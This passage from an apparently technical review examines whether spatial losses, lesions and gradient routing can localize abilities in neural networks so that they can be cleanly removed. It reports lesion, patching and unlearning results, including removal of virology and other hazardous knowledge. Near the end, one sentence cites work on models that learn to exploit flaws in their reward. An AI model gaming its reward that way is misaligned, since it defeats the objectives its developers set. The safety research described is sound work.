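Circuits from an ordinary dense network missed the full network's output by 8.94 for loops and 7.12 for lines. L1 alone reduced these errors to 2.34 and 1.38, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than from the distance penalty or swaps. The loop circuit from the BIMT network classified 3s and 8s with 97.04% accuracy, compared with 96.08% for the one from the L1 network. Finding circuits in the BIMT network took 0.6% less time than in the L1 network for loops and 1.8% less for lines.

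Nainani trained one network of each kind and calculated the margins of error by resampling images. The margins therefore leave out the variation between training runs, which may be larger than some of these differences.

The larger problem with using circuit discovery for excision is that it tests whether a small set of units can do a job alone, not whether the rest of the network can still do it without them. In the toy network with three A units, one A unit and its connections would be a good circuit for the signal u, but deleting it would leave two other units carrying the same signal. A sparse circuit is a promising place to cut, but the test doesn't show that cutting it would remove the ability, or that a network without its loop detector could still detect lines.

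### Lesions in networks with maps

Blauch and colleagues cut regions out of their trained Interactive Topographic Network (ITN). They set the activity of 20% of the units in its last spatial layer, about 205 of the 1,024 on a sheet, to zero at every time step. Before the damage, the network recognized faces with 86.4% accuracy, objects with 81.8% and scenes with 65.9%.

In one kind of lesion, Blauch and colleagues removed a circle of units centred on the peak of the map for faces, objects or scenes. Recognition fell most in the target domain, but it also fell significantly in the other two. Because a circle may fit a patch badly, they also removed the 20% of units most selective for each domain, wherever they were on the sheet, and found a similar pattern. They conclude that imperfectly shaped patches may explain some of the damage to the other domains but not all of it, and that the organization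 is "not strictly modular".

The circular lesion had about the same effect as removing units selected one by one, so the map had brought the relevant units close enough together to remove with one cut. The remaining collateral damage comes from what those units do, and rearranging the sheet would not prevent it. ITN's layer normalization may add to the damage, because it lets a lesion disturb distant units even without long connections. Its penalty may also contribute, because it is a version of Jacobs and Jordan's and does not limit the weight of a few strong connections.

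Another of their measurements makes a permanent loss unlikely. For each position, they tested how well the nearest 102 units alone could tell apart the members of each domain. Every neighbourhood did substantially better than chance in all three domains, so even those outside the face patch carried information about which face was in the picture. After a lesion, a network could probably learn to use that information by changing the connections to its outputs, without relearning faces.

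Topo-Omni, the multimodal model with a smoothness loss on one continuous sheet, gave a cleaner result. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports that suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision layers brought face identification close to zero but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects reduced face identification only modestly. In the reverse experiment, the developers pushed 15% of the face-selective units toward the activity they show for faces, and the model reported a face in almost every picture.

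These results pass the first two tests reasonably well, but they don't show that the smoothness loss was responsible. The developers acknowledge that researchers can find selective units in a model without a map and silence them in the same way. Their control had about as many selective units, with about the same selectivity. They argue that the map helps by grouping these units compactly enough to treat as one region. This matters when an intervention can only target whole regions, as with a magnetic pulse to the brain, but software can silence any list of units, however scattered.

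Selective damage also occurs in ordinary language models, so it doesn't require a spatial loss. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose units have no positions on a sheet. In all four domains tested, accuracy fell more when the researchers removed units associated with that domain than when they removed units associated with other domains. This held whether they set the activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they would have on an input with a different answer. The last method caused the largest drops, because it pushes the model toward a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The sizes of lesion effects are therefore hard to compare across methods.

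Cutting out a region can affect one ability selectively and still leave much of that ability in the rest of the network. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) ranked the components of three ordinary language models by their causal effect on answers to WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The top 20% of components accounted for 58%, 51% and 47% of the total effect, and the top 40% for 79%, 74% and 70%. Cutting out the top fifth would leave about half of the measured effect. For a clean cut, a spatial loss would have to concentrate an ability in fewer components than this and place them together.

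### More causal weight, but not in one place

Ranka and colleagues tested whether spatial training concentrates an ability in this way. Their version of TopoLoss smooths the weights of adjacent units, not their responses, so the results don't directly apply to an activation-smoothness loss. They trained vision transformers on photographs from 100 categories, applying the loss to the output weights of the attention layers. They trained three networks at each loss strength (0, 0.1 and 1).

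For each of 20 categories, the researchers found the 16 units that the category activated most. They ran the network on an image from another category, replaced those units' activations with their values for an image from the original category, and measured how much the network's score changed. They repeated this with 16 random units and divided the first change by the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the selected units influenced the output no more than random ones.

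| Strength of the loss | Patching ratio | Average distance between the 16 units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 grid steps | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 grid steps | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 grid steps | 59.6% |

The ratio rose by 66% between the weakest and strongest settings, so the most active units gained causal influence relative to the rest. But they were only 6.1% closer together. Random units on this 16 × 24 sheet would be 10.62 steps apart on average, compared with about 2.1 steps for 16 units in a compact 4 × 4 block. Even with the strongest loss, the important units were therefore scattered over most of the sheet, so any region large enough to contain them would also contain many others.

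The middle row suggests that the two effects have different causes. At a strength of 0.1, the ratio had already risen by more than half of its total increase, while the distance had not changed significantly. Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units "topographic clusters", but they selected the units by activation alone, and the distances don't support the name.

The statistical evidence for a difference between strengths 0 and 1 is also weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. That value treats each of the 60 combinations of category and network as a separate observation, but the 20 categories tested in one network are all affected by the same chance variation in its training. With one average per network, the p-value is 0.082. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

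Even a high ratio would not show that a region can be cut out cleanly. Copying activations into a network shows that the units can push it toward a category, but not that the network needs them to recognize that category. The measure also doesn't capture effects on other categories. Individual units were about as selective with the loss at full strength (0.236 on average) as without it (0.234), so removing them could well damage several categories at once.

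### Training a network to lose a part

No published study appears to have trained a network with either spatial loss, removed a region, and then checked whether retraining restored the lost ability. Two papers come closest. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) suggests using "spatial correlations among neurons" to make removal more selective, but leaves the idea to future research. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) examines when a network's structure makes unlearning possible, but it studies a different kind of layer, whose units have no positions.

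*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing test for a method that aims more directly at making a region removable. The method uses each training example's label to determine which parts of the network the example can change. All the units help produce the answer, but when an example concerns the ability the researchers want to remove, a mask blocks its gradients from reaching most of the network. What the network learns from these examples then accumulates in a chosen set of units, which the researchers delete after training. The units need no positions, since a list is enough to define the region.

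In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They routed words from those stories to extra units, deleted the units, briefly trained the model on other stories to repair it, and then trained it on 64 of the forest stories. They compared it with models including one that had never seen the forest stories and one treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a finished model's internal representation of unwanted text.

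When all the forest stories were labelled, the model trained without them was the most resistant to retraining. Retraining undid most of RMU's effect. Gradient routing left a higher loss on forest stories than RMU did, but it also made the model worse in general. After correcting for this, the two methods were about equal. Combining them worked better than either alone. Training a network so that a region can be removed doesn't guarantee that the region can be removed cleanly.

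A larger experiment shows how much repair a model may need after a region is cut out. Cloud and colleagues took a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 word fragments related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. The table gives the rise in loss after they deleted those units, and after they then repaired the model with 32 steps on general text and retrained it for up to 20 steps on two virology texts.

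| | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology texts | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the deletion, the model had lost more on general text than on virology, so the cut alone badly failed the second test. The repair restored most of the general ability, but a larger share of the virology loss remained. After the repair, the model gave the correct next fragment about 17% less probability in virology texts and about 3% less in general text. This is evidence of selective removal, but the lasting loss was much smaller than the initial damage.

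Later versions train the network partly with the region switched off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this on some ordinary text, so that the model's other abilities don't come to depend on the removable units. Neither spatial loss includes this step. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed the units that had learned from biology articles, and measured how much biology text the model needed to match the performance of an ordinary model again.

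| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million word fragments |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Removing the routed units | 92 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |

By this measure, a model that had learned biology and then lost the units was as slow to relearn it as one that had never read the articles, as it should be if the excision was clean. The drawback was that the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general knowledge.

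Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, obtained a similar result with a small extra module for each removable topic. They scored a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so 1 means equal performance. They retrained a 26-million-parameter model, originally trained on short stories, on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

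| | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Never trained on the topics | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The model still scored 0.77 on the removed topics because stories on different topics share most of their language. A model that had never trained on those topics scored almost the same. Retraining raised both scores by 0.09, so the first model's rise from 0.77 to 0.86 looks like ordinary learning rather than the return of a hidden ability. By contrast, the model that unlearned the topics after training recovered almost completely.

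Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The modules continued to match models trained without the data. The removed subjects became harder to recover as the models grew, but the original training data also grew while the amount of retraining text stayed fixed. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that learn to exploit flaws in their reward.

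Gradient routing requires researchers to decide before training which abilities they may want to remove, and to label examples of them. A spatial loss needs no labels, which would make it more useful for abilities that nobody had thought to label. Gradient routing can work with incomplete labels, however. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled examples. They suggest that once a module has begun to specialize in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled examples of that subject.
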